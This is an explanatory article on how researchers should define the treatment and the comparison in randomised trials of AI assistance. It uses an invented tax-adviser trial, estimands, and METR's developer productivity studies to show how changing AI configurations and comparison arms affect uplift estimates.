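# How to define and fix the treatment in randomised studies of AI assistance

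## Background: what a randomised study of AI assistance compares

A randomised study of AI assistance measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance at a task. Researchers recruit participants, randomly choose who gets access, set everyone the same work and compare the results. The people who get access form the AI arm, while the others form the comparison arm and use an alternative, such as web search, other software or their usual tools. The treatment is whatever the AI arm gets and the comparison arm does not, including any instructions or training that come with the AI system.

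Writers on AI policy often call such a trial a "human uplift study". Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, use the term "AI evaluation RCT" (randomised controlled trial) and document how loosely organisations use the word "uplift". The UK AI Safety Institute has applied it to the help that bad actors might get from AI systems, while OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, has meant changes in performance from one model version to the next. For a trial, uplift is best taken as the difference in task performance that assignment to the AI arm causes, which can be zero or negative. For example, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, run in collaboration with Boston Consulting Group, in which AI assistance improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on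 others of seemingly similar difficulty.

### Who runs these studies, and which decisions rest on them

Much of this research comes from economists and management researchers. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers in several industries for six months, half of whom had access to a generative AI tool. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on product ideas with or without AI, and either alone or with a colleague. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, tested a drafting assistant with patent lawyers over three months. According to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, 133 lawyers at 11 US firms took part and 91 completed the protocol. Google paid for that trial, and six of its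 researchers co-wrote the paper. AI developers thus fund and co-write some of this research as well as supplying the tools.

Researchers also run such trials in medicine, schools and courts. The reference list of *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) includes a study by Bean, Payne and colleagues of language models as medical assistants for the general public, and another of AI help in interpreting cardiotocography, the recording of a baby's heart rate during labour. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports a trial of a lesson planner called Aila with 464 teachers in English schools. La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* describes a study in which researchers evaluated an assistant named JudgeGPT, together with several forms of training, among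 1,559 judges in Pakistan.

Safety evaluators ask whether an AI system would help someone do serious harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of whether large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) help novices do work in a physical laboratory. Models already outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but testing a model alone cannot show whether a novice knows what to ask it or can act on the answer in the laboratory.

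The decisions at stake vary accordingly, from a law firm choosing whether to buy a drafting tool to a school choosing whether to let teachers plan with one. For the most capable models, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points to the EU AI Act, which mandates evaluations, to New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which require public reporting of safety evaluations, and to the risk thresholds that developers have set for themselves. "Evaluation" in these texts covers much besides randomised trials. Still, uplift results increasingly inform decisions about releasing a model, where a wrong estimate could do much more harm than buying a software licence that turns out to be useless.

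### Two outcomes for one person

In a hypothetical trial, the organisers recruit 400 junior tax advisers and give each of them one client case to solve in three hours. They randomly assign 200 advisers to the AI arm, with access to an AI assistant, and 200 to the comparison arm, without it. Examiners who do not know which arm an adviser is in mark each answer as a pass or a fail.

Before the draw, an adviser has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is her result if she has access, and Y(0) is her result if she does not. The effect of access on her is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the effect is 1 when access turns a fail into a pass, −1 when it turns a pass into a fail, and 0 when it does not change the result. She sits the case only once, so one of the two outcomes always remains unknown. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) arranges the potential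 outcomes of all participants in a table with one row per person and two columns, and any experiment reveals half of the entries.

| Invented adviser | Y(1), with access | Y(0), without access | Effect | Arm | Result on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +1 | AI | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | comparison | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | AI | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1 | comparison | 1 |

In a real trial nobody could fill in the effect column. The average effect is within reach all the same, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

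τ = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)] = (average of the first column) − (average of the second column)

Here n is the number of participants and i indexes them. Researchers need only the two column averages to estimate τ, and random assignment lets them estimate both. The 200 advisers in the AI arm are a random half of the 400, so their pass rate estimates the average of the whole first column without systematic error. The pass rate in the comparison arm estimates the average of the second column in the same way.

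Without the random draw, comparing the two groups no longer reliably estimates the average effect, as Ding shows with a simulation of 500 patients in which a treatment's average effect is about −0.5. A "perfect doctor" knows each patient's own effect and treats only those whom the treatment will not harm. The treated patients then do better than the untreated by 2.17, so a treatment that is harmful on average looks very beneficial. A "clueless doctor" tosses a coin for each patient and gets a difference of −0.55, close to the true effect. A firm that gives AI licences to the employees who seem most likely to benefit, and later compares them with everyone else, is much more like the perfect doctor than the clueless one.

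In the invented trial, 80 of the 200 advisers in the comparison arm pass (40%) and 104 of the 200 in the AI arm (52%). The estimated uplift is 12 percentage points. Its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance in the draw could move the estimate, is

√(0.52 × 0.48/200 + 0.40 × 0.60/200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 2 to 22 points. If the organisers repeated the trial many times, roughly 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true average effect. The interval covers only chance variation, so the same counts of passes and fails would produce the same interval whatever assistant the AI arm had used.

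An average effect can also hide harm to some people. A 12-point rise in the pass rate could mean that access turned a fail into a pass for 12% of the advisers and harmed nobody, or that it turned a fail into a pass for 30% and a pass into a fail for 18%. Each arm's pass rate would be the same in both cases, so the trial cannot distinguish them.

The two-column table requires two conditions. First, one adviser's result must not depend on who else has access. This condition fails if people in the AI arm pass answers to friends in the other arm. Second, "with access" must be defined precisely enough that each adviser has a single result to enter in that column, a condition known as consistency.

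The 12 points are an intention-to-treat effect, meaning the effect of being assigned access, whether or not the participant used it. Advisers assigned to the AI arm count in it even if they never open the assistant, because the draw made the two arms comparable as whole groups. Advisers who ignore the assistant may well be the more confident ones, and dropping them would leave their counterparts in the comparison arm, where nobody can identify them. Non-use is common enough to matter. The Education Endowment Foundation reports that 81% of teachers in the AI arm of the Aila trial used the planner at least once, so nearly a fifth never did. The effect among people who use the assistant only because the draw gave them access is a different quantity, and estimating it requires records of use.

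### What lies behind the chat window

A person using a chat window sees only their question and the reply. Several components sit between the two, and the organisation that runs the service can change any of them separately.

When a tax adviser types in a question about a client's pension, the software puts a system prompt in front of it before sending it to the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, usually invisible to the user, which might require short answers or a citation for every rule. The software also adds the earlier part of the conversation and perhaps some passages from a library of tax documents. The model takes in all of this text and generates a reply piece by piece. One setting controls how much randomness enters the choice of each piece, and on many recent models another controls how much intermediate reasoning comes before the answer.

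Partway through its answer, the model may output a request for a web search or a calculation. The surrounding software, which engineers call scaffolding, carries out the request and returns the result so the model can continue. Scaffolding can give a model tools, memory, document retrieval or the ability to work through many steps before it replies. There may also be safeguards, such as a filter that blocks the question or the finished answer, or training that makes the model likely to refuse certain requests. The interface determines whether the adviser can upload the client's file, see the sources or copy the text into her own document.

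The AI configuration consists of the model and all these other parts. A product name such as "ChatGPT" or "Copilot" is not enough to identify it. In one of the trials announced in the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*, the Behavioural Insights Team will compare revision with a guided mode of Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini, revision with a standard mode, and revision without AI. The two modes have the same product name, and the trial is being run because they may teach pupils differently.

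### Why a chatbot is harder to define than a pill

Patients in a drug trial may skip doses, but every tablet of the drug has the same composition. In a study of AI assistance, two people with "access to a chatbot" may have received different models, or the same model with web search on for only one of them. One may also have been taught how to use it.

"AI assistance" has meant different things in recent experiments. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), the AI arm worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model had already been given each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer immediately by asking. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) gave its AI arm a short tutorial and then a chat window based on the older GPT-4.1. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants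 had GPT-4o on the task page and could not move on until they had sent it at least one prompt, so the treatment included a requirement to use it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) screened participants for prompting skill and used an assistant designed so that variation in the correctness of its answers would not affect the results.

Each of these choices suits its own experiment, but it would be a mistake to treat "the effect of AI access" as the same quantity in all four. The fraction study, for example, bears on what happens when a correct answer is always one click away, which differs from consulting an assistant that is sometimes wrong. Published reports do not always include enough detail for a reader to see such differences. According to Kelly and colleagues, trials often under-report or omit details such as model version, prompts, settings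 and interface design, and many existing guidelines for trials assume that the treatment stays the same throughout.

The best evidence on how researchers handle this problem in practice comes from interviews by Paskov and colleagues. In July and August 2025 they approached 53 people experienced in running uplift studies of language models, and 16 agreed to talk. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which 15 were randomised trials that gave at least one arm access to a model and at least one arm no access. Six studies dealt with biology or biological risk, and seven aimed at least in part to assess worst-case misuse. The median study had 110 participants, and the range was from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000. Three of the studies will probably never be published because of security or commercial secrecy.

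The team identified nine methodological challenges from the transcripts and rated how far each stems from the nature of language models. Only intervention fidelity got the top rating, "LLM-native". Intervention fidelity is whether the treatment participants receive matches the one in the study's design. One interviewee, who worked on a cybersecurity study, said that the same model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier release was no longer available. A three-month trial that spanned such an update would mix two treatments, possibly without the researchers running it knowing.

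Paskov and colleagues produced the rating themselves. Two of them scored the challenges independently and a third settled disagreements; the interviewees did not take part in the scoring. The team describes poor visibility of model versions as a common problem among interviewees but does not count how many raised it. The sample could not support a reliable rate anyway, since 14 of the 16 interviewees were based at US institutions and only one was at an AI company. Surgery and psychotherapy also reach patients in varying forms, but an outside company's update does not change a surgeon's technique overnight for every patient in a trial.

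A median of 110 participants makes the problem worse. With 55 people in each arm and the pass rates of the invented trial, the 95% interval for the uplift would run from about −6 to 30 points. If the assistant changed halfway through and the AI arm's pass rate moved by ten points, researchers could not tell that shift from chance variation. They would need records of the AI configuration to detect that the assistant had changed.

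## Choosing the treatment and the comparison from the question

The treatment in a trial should match the options open to the people who will use the result. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a programme that encourages new mothers to breastfeed. A health authority can only decide whether to offer the programme, so it needs to know the effect of the offer. A mother decides whether to join the programme, whether to start breastfeeding and whether to continue for three months. Each of these is a separate treatment, with its own effect on the baby's weight.

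In the invented trial, the tax firm can buy licences for the assistant but cannot make its advisers use it well, so it needs to know the effect of giving them access. An adviser who already has a licence and is deciding whether to use the assistant on a case needs to know the effect of using it. If the assistant's developer is deciding whether to release a new version, it needs to know what that version adds to what people already have. A trial with two arms usually serves only one of these decisions well.

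### Four questions about one assistant

Most studies of AI assistance try to answer one of the four questions in the table below. The pass rates of 40% and 52% come from the invented trial, and the other rates are invented here for the same advisers. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example through better prompts, more tools, more computing time per answer or further training.

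| Question | AI arm | Comparison arm | Invented pass rates | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do advisers achieve now with the product as sold? | Assistant with default settings | Usual tools, no assistant | 52% and 40% | 12 points |
| What could they achieve with good elicitation or years of practice? | Same model, set up by specialists and used by highly practised advisers | Usual tools, no assistant | 64% and 40% | 24 points |
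| What does a new model add to an older one? | Assistant running the new model | Same assistant running last year's model | 52% and 48% | 4 points |
| What does one component add? | Assistant with a library of tax documents | Same assistant without the library | 52% and 45% | 7 points |

Someone who takes the 12 points as the most the model can contribute underestimates it by half. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained of this confusion in safety work. A study measures how well people use an AI system today, but the safety question is often how well they would perform a few years after its launch, when they are much better at using it. This mistake loses a tax firm some money, but a developer that makes it about help with biological weapons may release a model that becomes dangerous as its users improve.

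The opposite mistake is to buy licences based on the 24-point effect. The firm's own unpractised staff would be using the default settings, so the effect would be closer to 12 points. The 24-point effect is also much harder to estimate, because no trial can give its participants years of practice. Researchers can train people, recruit skilled users or have specialists configure the assistant, but each of these only approximates long practice. If they recruit skilled users, both arms must come from that pool, or the estimate will mix the effect of the assistant with other differences between skilled users and everyone else.

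A 4-point gain over last year's model understates the total effect of AI assistance, because last year's model already added 8 points over the usual tools. The gap grows over a series of releases. If a developer compares each model only with its predecessor and finds a 4-point gain five times in a row, pass rates have risen by 20 points, but no single trial has shown more than 4. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem. A developer can avoid it by including a fixed reference point, such as an arm with no assistant, in every trial.

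The 7-point gain from the document library applies only to the assistant it was tested with. A model that already knew the tax rules would gain less from the library, and one that could not search it properly might gain nothing. Researchers also cannot add up the effects of separate components to get the effect of the whole assistant, because each component's effect depends on the others. If they need to know the effect of a component and of the whole assistant, they can use three arms, as in the Behavioural Insights Team's trial of a guided mode, a standard mode and no AI. Comparing the two modes gives the effect of the guidance, and comparing either mode with no AI gives the effect of that whole mode.

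For the most capable models, European regulation leans towards the question about good elicitation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, lists human uplift studies as an example evaluation method but does not require them. Under its appendix on evaluations, signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what misuse actors could realistically manage and the tools the model is likely to have in use. If the threat is a skilled team with its own software, a trial of novices using a default chat window would therefore be weak evidence under the code. A trial with expert prompting would overstate the risk from a lone novice.

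### Writing the question as an estimand

Drug regulators have a standard format for specifying these choices. In 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets technical guidelines for drug trials, adopted an addendum known as ICH E9(R1). Under it, researchers write down the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before they choose a design or a statistical method. An estimand has five attributes: the treatment and its alternative, the population, the outcome measured on each participant, the handling of "intercurrent events", and the summary that compares the arms. Intercurrent events, such as a patient switching drugs, happen after treatment starts and change what the outcome means or whether it exists. In a trial of access, assignment is the natural point at which to say treatment starts.

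A full estimand for the invented trial, written for a firm that is deciding whether to buy, could look like this:

| Attribute | Invented trial |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Three hours with the assistant's standard licence, as sold on the first day of the trial, with default settings and the supplier's start-up guide |
| Alternative | The same three hours with the firm's usual software and web search, including any AI summaries on the results page, but no AI assistant |
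| Population | Junior tax advisers at firms that are considering the licence |
| Outcome | Pass or fail on one client case, marked by examiners who do not know the arm |
| Intercurrent events | Never opening the assistant, using another chatbot, or an ordinary outage: the result counts as it stands. Leaving early: a fail. A breakdown of the trial's own login system: the result the adviser would have had without it |
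| Summary | Difference between the two pass rates, in percentage points |

The row on intercurrent events uses three of the guideline's five strategies. The "treatment policy" strategy counts a result whether or not the event occurred, and corresponds to the intention-to-treat effect. It suits ordinary outages because a firm that buys the product will face them too. The "composite" strategy makes the event part of the outcome, for example by counting leaving early as a fail. The "hypothetical" strategy uses the result that would have occurred without the event, which researchers can't observe and need assumptions to estimate. They should keep this strategy for events that the decision-maker will never face, such as a fault in the trial's own login page.

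Under the "principal stratum" strategy, researchers estimate the effect only in people who would behave in a certain way under a given assignment, such as those who would use the assistant if they had it. The "while on treatment" strategy counts only what happens before the event. It has little use in a three-hour test with a single mark, but in a three-month trial it could mean counting the documents that each adviser drafts while her licence is active.

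These choices can change the result considerably. Suppose ten advisers in the AI arm left early and nobody in the comparison arm did. If the organisers count the ten as fails, the AI arm's pass rate is 104 out of 200, or 52%. If they exclude the ten, the pass rate is 104 out of 190, or about 55%, and the uplift rises from 12 percentage points to nearly 15, although no adviser did any better.

### Pragmatic and explanatory trials

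Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch's 1967 distinction between explanatory and pragmatic trials helps with the first two rows of the estimand. An explanatory trial tests whether a treatment has an effect of its own under controlled conditions. A pragmatic trial compares the options that someone will actually choose between. Their example was a drug that makes tumours more sensitive to radiotherapy and must be taken for 30 days beforehand. Researchers who want to know whether the drug sensitises tumours should make the comparison patients wait 30 days too, so that the arms differ only in the drug. If they want to know which course of treatment is better, they should start the comparison patients on radiotherapy at once, because no doctor who had decided against the drug would make them wait.

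The same problem arises when an AI assistant takes time to learn. If advisers in the AI arm spend the first half hour of their three hours on an introduction to the assistant, the organisers can give the comparison arm either the full three hours to work on the case or two and a half, so that working time is equal. A firm considering the product needs the first design, because its staff would also spend time learning to use the assistant, while someone studying how much the assistant helps per minute of work needs the second. Both designs are sound, and the uplift may well be larger in the second.

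Trials are usually pragmatic in some respects and explanatory in others, so trialists using the PRECIS-2 tool (2015) score nine aspects of a design separately, including who is eligible, how flexibly staff deliver the treatment and how strictly they hold participants to it. For AI assistance, the scores on flexibility matter most. An experiment is at the explanatory end if participants must prompt the model before they can move on, and at the pragmatic end if they can ignore the assistant.

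### Fixing the form or the function

Researchers who have chosen a product as their treatment must still decide what should stay the same from one participant, site or month to the next. Public-health researchers have debated this for decades, because a health programme that suits one town may not suit another. In *Complex interventions* (2004), Penelope Hawe, Alan Shiell and Therese Riley proposed standardising the function of each part of a programme and letting its form vary. For example, every site in a trial would have to inform its patients in a way that suits local language and literacy, whereas the usual approach is for every site to hand out the same information kit. In their view, sites that adapt the material deliver the same intervention, while a site that hands out the standard kit to patients who cannot read it does not, because the kit fails to inform them.

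The argument against this is that almost any activity can be described as serving a given function. If sites do different things and the trial finds no effect, readers cannot tell whether informing patients is useless or whether some sites informed them badly. If the trial does find an effect, people in another town do not know what to copy. Goetghebeur and colleagues recommend defining a treatment as precisely as the data allow, for a related reason. When a treatment has several versions, the estimate averages over whatever mix of versions the study happened to contain.

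In a study of AI assistance, a treatment fixed by form is one snapshot with its exact settings. A snapshot is a dated model release that the provider promises not to change while offering it. A treatment fixed by function might be "the best assistant on sale that month". The snapshot is the right choice when the decision concerns that one release, such as a developer's decision whether to launch it. Other researchers can also repeat the trial for as long as the provider offers the snapshot. It is a poor choice for setting a firm's policy on AI assistance, because the firm will probably be buying something newer by the time the results appear.

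"The best assistant on sale" fits the firm's decision better, provided the protocol includes a rule for finding it. The rule should specify who chooses, when, and by what test or ranking. Without one, the organisers could pick a favourite and call it the best, or switch products halfway through if the results disappoint them. For a short trial, a sensible compromise is to choose the assistant by function and then freeze its form. In the invented trial, the organisers could apply their rule a week before the start, record the exact AI configuration it selects, and use that configuration for all 200 advisers. In a year-long trial, freezing would mean testing a product that the firm's staff would long since have replaced, so the organisers may prefer to let it change and keep dated records.

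### What the comparison arm gets

Uplift is measured relative to a comparison arm, and Paskov and colleagues found wide variation in what that arm could use. Some of the studies they discussed restricted it to basic internet search or other tools without AI, and others gave it access to human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that even a comparison "without AI" includes some earlier technology. Programmers who worked without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, already had editors that completed words and lines.

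A comparison arm with no AI lets a study measure AI's total contribution to the task. This is useful for tracking change over many years because the reference point stays the same. But fewer and fewer real workplaces operate without AI, and people used to AI may perform worse without it than they did before they first used it. Part of the measured uplift would then come from people in the comparison arm having lost the habit of working without AI.

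An "internet only" comparison used to be a natural stand-in for life before chatbots, especially in studies of misuse, which asked what a model adds to information that anyone can find. But in 2024 Google began putting AI-written summaries above many of its search results, so an ordinary search may now return an AI answer to the same question a participant would have asked a chatbot. Researchers can block these summaries, which makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic, since few people still search without them. They can also allow the summaries and report the uplift as the gain over present-day search. In the invented trial, if the comparison arm's pass rate were 36% with summaries blocked and 40% with them allowed, the same assistant would show an uplift of 16 points or 12. If a report described its comparison only as "web search", readers couldn't tell which of the two it meant.

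Last year's model is the right comparison when researchers want to measure the effect of an upgrade or the risk added by releasing a new model. For a release, the better comparison may be another company's model, since a new system gives attackers little extra help if they can already download an equally capable one. The available alternatives improve over time, so a comparison arm that was realistic when the researchers designed the trial can be out of date when they publish.

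Usual practice, meaning whatever people would have used anyway, is a suitable comparison for most purchasing decisions. It can include a lot of AI use, and it differs between firms. If half of the advisers in the comparison arm already pay for a chatbot themselves, a small uplift may mean only that the firm's product is no better than theirs. Researchers who choose this comparison therefore need to find out what usual practice consisted of, and to distinguish permitted AI use from contamination, which is AI use that the trial forbids. Interviewees suggested that the field agree on standard comparison bundles for common settings, such as academic research or professional services, so that readers could compare trials.

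### METR's first developer study

Two trials with software developers by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, show how a "no AI" comparison can change within a single year. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers were paid $150 an hour to work on large, mature software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned every task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", so each developer worked under both conditions.

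"AI allowed" meant that the developer could use any AI tool or model, or none if they did not expect it to help. METR gave developers basic training and subscriptions to Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, but did not require them to use Cursor. "AI disallowed" meant no generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models. Developers could still use search engines, even though some use AI behind the scenes. The treatment was therefore permission to use any AI tools the developer preferred in early 2025, which specifies the function of the assistance but not its form. In the 44 usable screen recordings of "AI allowed" tasks that the researchers labelled, developers mostly used versions of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they prompted no model in 16.4%. They broke the ban in 3 of 54 labelled recordings of "AI disallowed" tasks.

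The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The quantity of interest was the percentage change in completion time:

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

In the raw averages, "AI allowed" tasks took 34% longer. By chance, though, the draw had put somewhat harder tasks in that group, as the developers' own forecasts indicated. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression:

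log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the draw allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's earlier forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β is the effect of allowing AI among tasks with the same forecast. A β of 0.174 means 19% more time, because e^0.174 ≈ 1.19. The published estimate was a 19% slowdown, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%.

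The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. This helps to explain how optional tools could slow anyone down. Developers who noticed that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it, but these developers thought it was saving them time.

The 19% answers the question about current use, for people who know their own code extremely well. Becker and colleagues warn against reading it as a limit on what AI could do with better elicitation or for other developers. Their data contain almost nothing on the effect of practice with the tool. The one developer known at the time to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor was faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported that he had had more than 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and including him brought the estimate for developers with more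 than 50 hours from a speedup of about 25% to roughly zero.

### The second study, and why its figures are unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Researchers again assigned tasks to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed" (METR, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). But over the year, many developers had adopted agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out long stretches of programming on their own, so developers who were allowed to use AI could now use much more powerful tools.

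| Group | Change in completion time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative figures mean that tasks took less time. Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the later results an unreliable signal of the current effect, mainly because developers increasingly refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI. Those who refused probably expected the most from it. Random assignment still makes a fair comparison among the tasks of the developers who stay, but those developers are no longer the population METR wanted to study. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common, but it believes from its interviews and surveys that developers' higher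 expectations of AI were the main cause.

In METR's surveys, between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. In a variant of the invented trial, suppose an adviser has ten cases of her own that she could submit, all of which would take equally long by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on seven cases and 50% on the other three, an average saving of 18.5%. If she holds back the three cases on which AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

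Some developers were also less likely to finish a submitted task if it was randomly assigned to the "AI disallowed" condition, and one finished none of those tasks. Because the abandoned tasks are missing mainly from one condition, the two sets of tasks are no longer comparable. If the abandoned tasks were the long ones, the average time for the remaining "AI disallowed" tasks would be misleadingly short. Tasks withheld before randomisation don't cause this problem, since they are missing from both conditions alike.

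Concurrent agents made it hard to measure how long each task took. A developer who spends an hour on one task while an agent works on another has no obvious way to divide that hour between them. If she reports the full hour for both tasks, AI looks slow, and if she reports only the minutes she spent typing prompts, it looks extremely fast. METR judged this problem less severe than the selection of developers and tasks, but considered the times unreliable for developers who worked this way.

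METR concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. The direction is plausible, but the argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI would speed up most. In the first study, developers were wrong on average even about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down. An outside reanalysis, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), offers some weak support for the assumption. It estimated a 6% speedup across the whole second sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying others, partly because it gave a larger contrast. TFD also gives a figure of 20%, meant to allow for the missing tasks and developers, but this assumes that half of them were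 missing and uses deliberately high values for their effects.

### Designs that could replace it

METR lists six alternatives. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay deal most directly with refusals, since more people will give up AI for two well-paid days than for months. They keep random assignment, but they cost more and leave less time for ordinary working habits to show. Fixed tasks, set by the researchers for everyone, would stop developers from holding back the tasks that suit AI best. But the first study was valuable because people did their own real work on code they knew, and fixed tasks would remove that.

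METR could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce the selection of tasks, but more developers would refuse to take part, because they would risk doing all their work in the study without AI. The estimates would also be less precise. With 57 developers, each arm would have only about 28, and the study could no longer remove the large differences between developers by comparing each one's work with and without AI.

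The other three options have no randomised comparison. Observational data on AI use cover far more people and tasks, but people who choose to use AI differ from those who do not. Tests of agents working alone measure what the agents can do without a person, which is not uplift. Questionnaires are cheap, and METR has since run one. In *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI made them a median of 3 times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

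Short, well-paid experiments look like the best of METR's six options for a randomised estimate of what AI adds to developers' work today. Another option, which METR does not list, is to compare newer AI tools with older ones. Developers who will not work without AI might agree to work with last year's tools, which would probably reduce both refusals and withheld tasks. This comparison would measure the gain from newer tools over older ones, not the total effect of AI.

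Letting people choose their own tasks raises a further difficulty, because AI changes which tasks are worth doing. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. When AI halves the time for code, she switches to four documents and eight pieces of code. Her old list took 8 hours and would now take 6, an uplift of 33%. Her new list takes 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 50%. The gain in the value of her work lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times code, as METR assumes for illustration, it rises from √16 to √32, or by 41%. This ordering of the three figures holds only for people who judge correctly where AI helps them and divide their time accordingly. The estimand for a productivity trial therefore has to specify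 which list of tasks counts, the one chosen without AI or the one chosen with it.

METR's *Investigación*, a list of its research with entries up to 26 August 2026, contains no randomised developer study after the February announcement of the redesign. In November 2026 METR published a report on Anthropic, but it has no random assignment. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores of the company's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This figure compares the pace of the whole company with its own past, so it is not an uplift for individual developers. Staff who used the most capable internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR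 treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them with little effort and faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

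## What the estimate means when the treatment varies

The developers in METR's trials could use any AI tool they liked, so "AI allowed" covered many different treatments. A randomised trial still estimates a real effect in such cases, which is the average effect of the versions participants received. But a different mix of versions could give a very different answer, and the trial's mix may never occur again.

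### One outcome for each treatment

The statistician Donald Rubin combined the two conditions behind the table of potential outcomes into one assumption, which he named the stable-unit-treatment-value assumption, or SUTVA. It holds that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and that a treatment has no versions that would lead to different outcomes for the same person. In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernán (2011, published in a journal in 2013) note that Rubin credited the condition about versions to Jerzy Neyman's work of 1935.

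Consistency connects the table to the data. If A is the arm (1 for the AI arm, 0 for the comparison arm) and Y is the result on record, then

Y = Y(a) whenever A = a.

An adviser in the AI arm who passed must therefore have a 1 in the "with access" column. This is almost trivially true when there is only one version of access. But suppose the supplier updates the assistant halfway through the trial, and an adviser would fail with the old release and pass with the new one. Her entry is then 0 or 1 depending on the date of her session, so Y(1) has no single value. Goetghebeur and colleagues point out that consistency also requires a treatment to have the same effect whether people receive it or choose it. An adviser who asks for a licence may well use the assistant differently from one who gets a licence in a draw.

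*Extending the sufficient component cause model to describe the Stable Unit Treatment* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) illustrates the problem with an imagined trial of cycling for weight loss. Everyone in one arm rides 30 miles a week on a local path. Part of the path is hilly and part is flat, and the researchers don't record who rides where. Some people would lose weight only on the hills, where they have to work hard, and others only on the flat, where they ride faster. The effect of "cycling" then depends on how many people rode each stretch and how many respond differently to the two, neither of which the researchers know.

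VanderWeele proposed a weaker condition in 2009, treatment-variation irrelevance. Write Y(a, k) for a person's outcome under treatment a in version k. The condition is

Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every person and every pair of versions k and k′.

Versions of the treatment can differ in any way that doesn't change the outcome. An update that only changes the typeface of the assistant's replies would almost certainly meet this condition. But the condition applies to each outcome separately. An update that makes the assistant reply twice as fast might leave the pass rate unchanged and still change how long advisers take.

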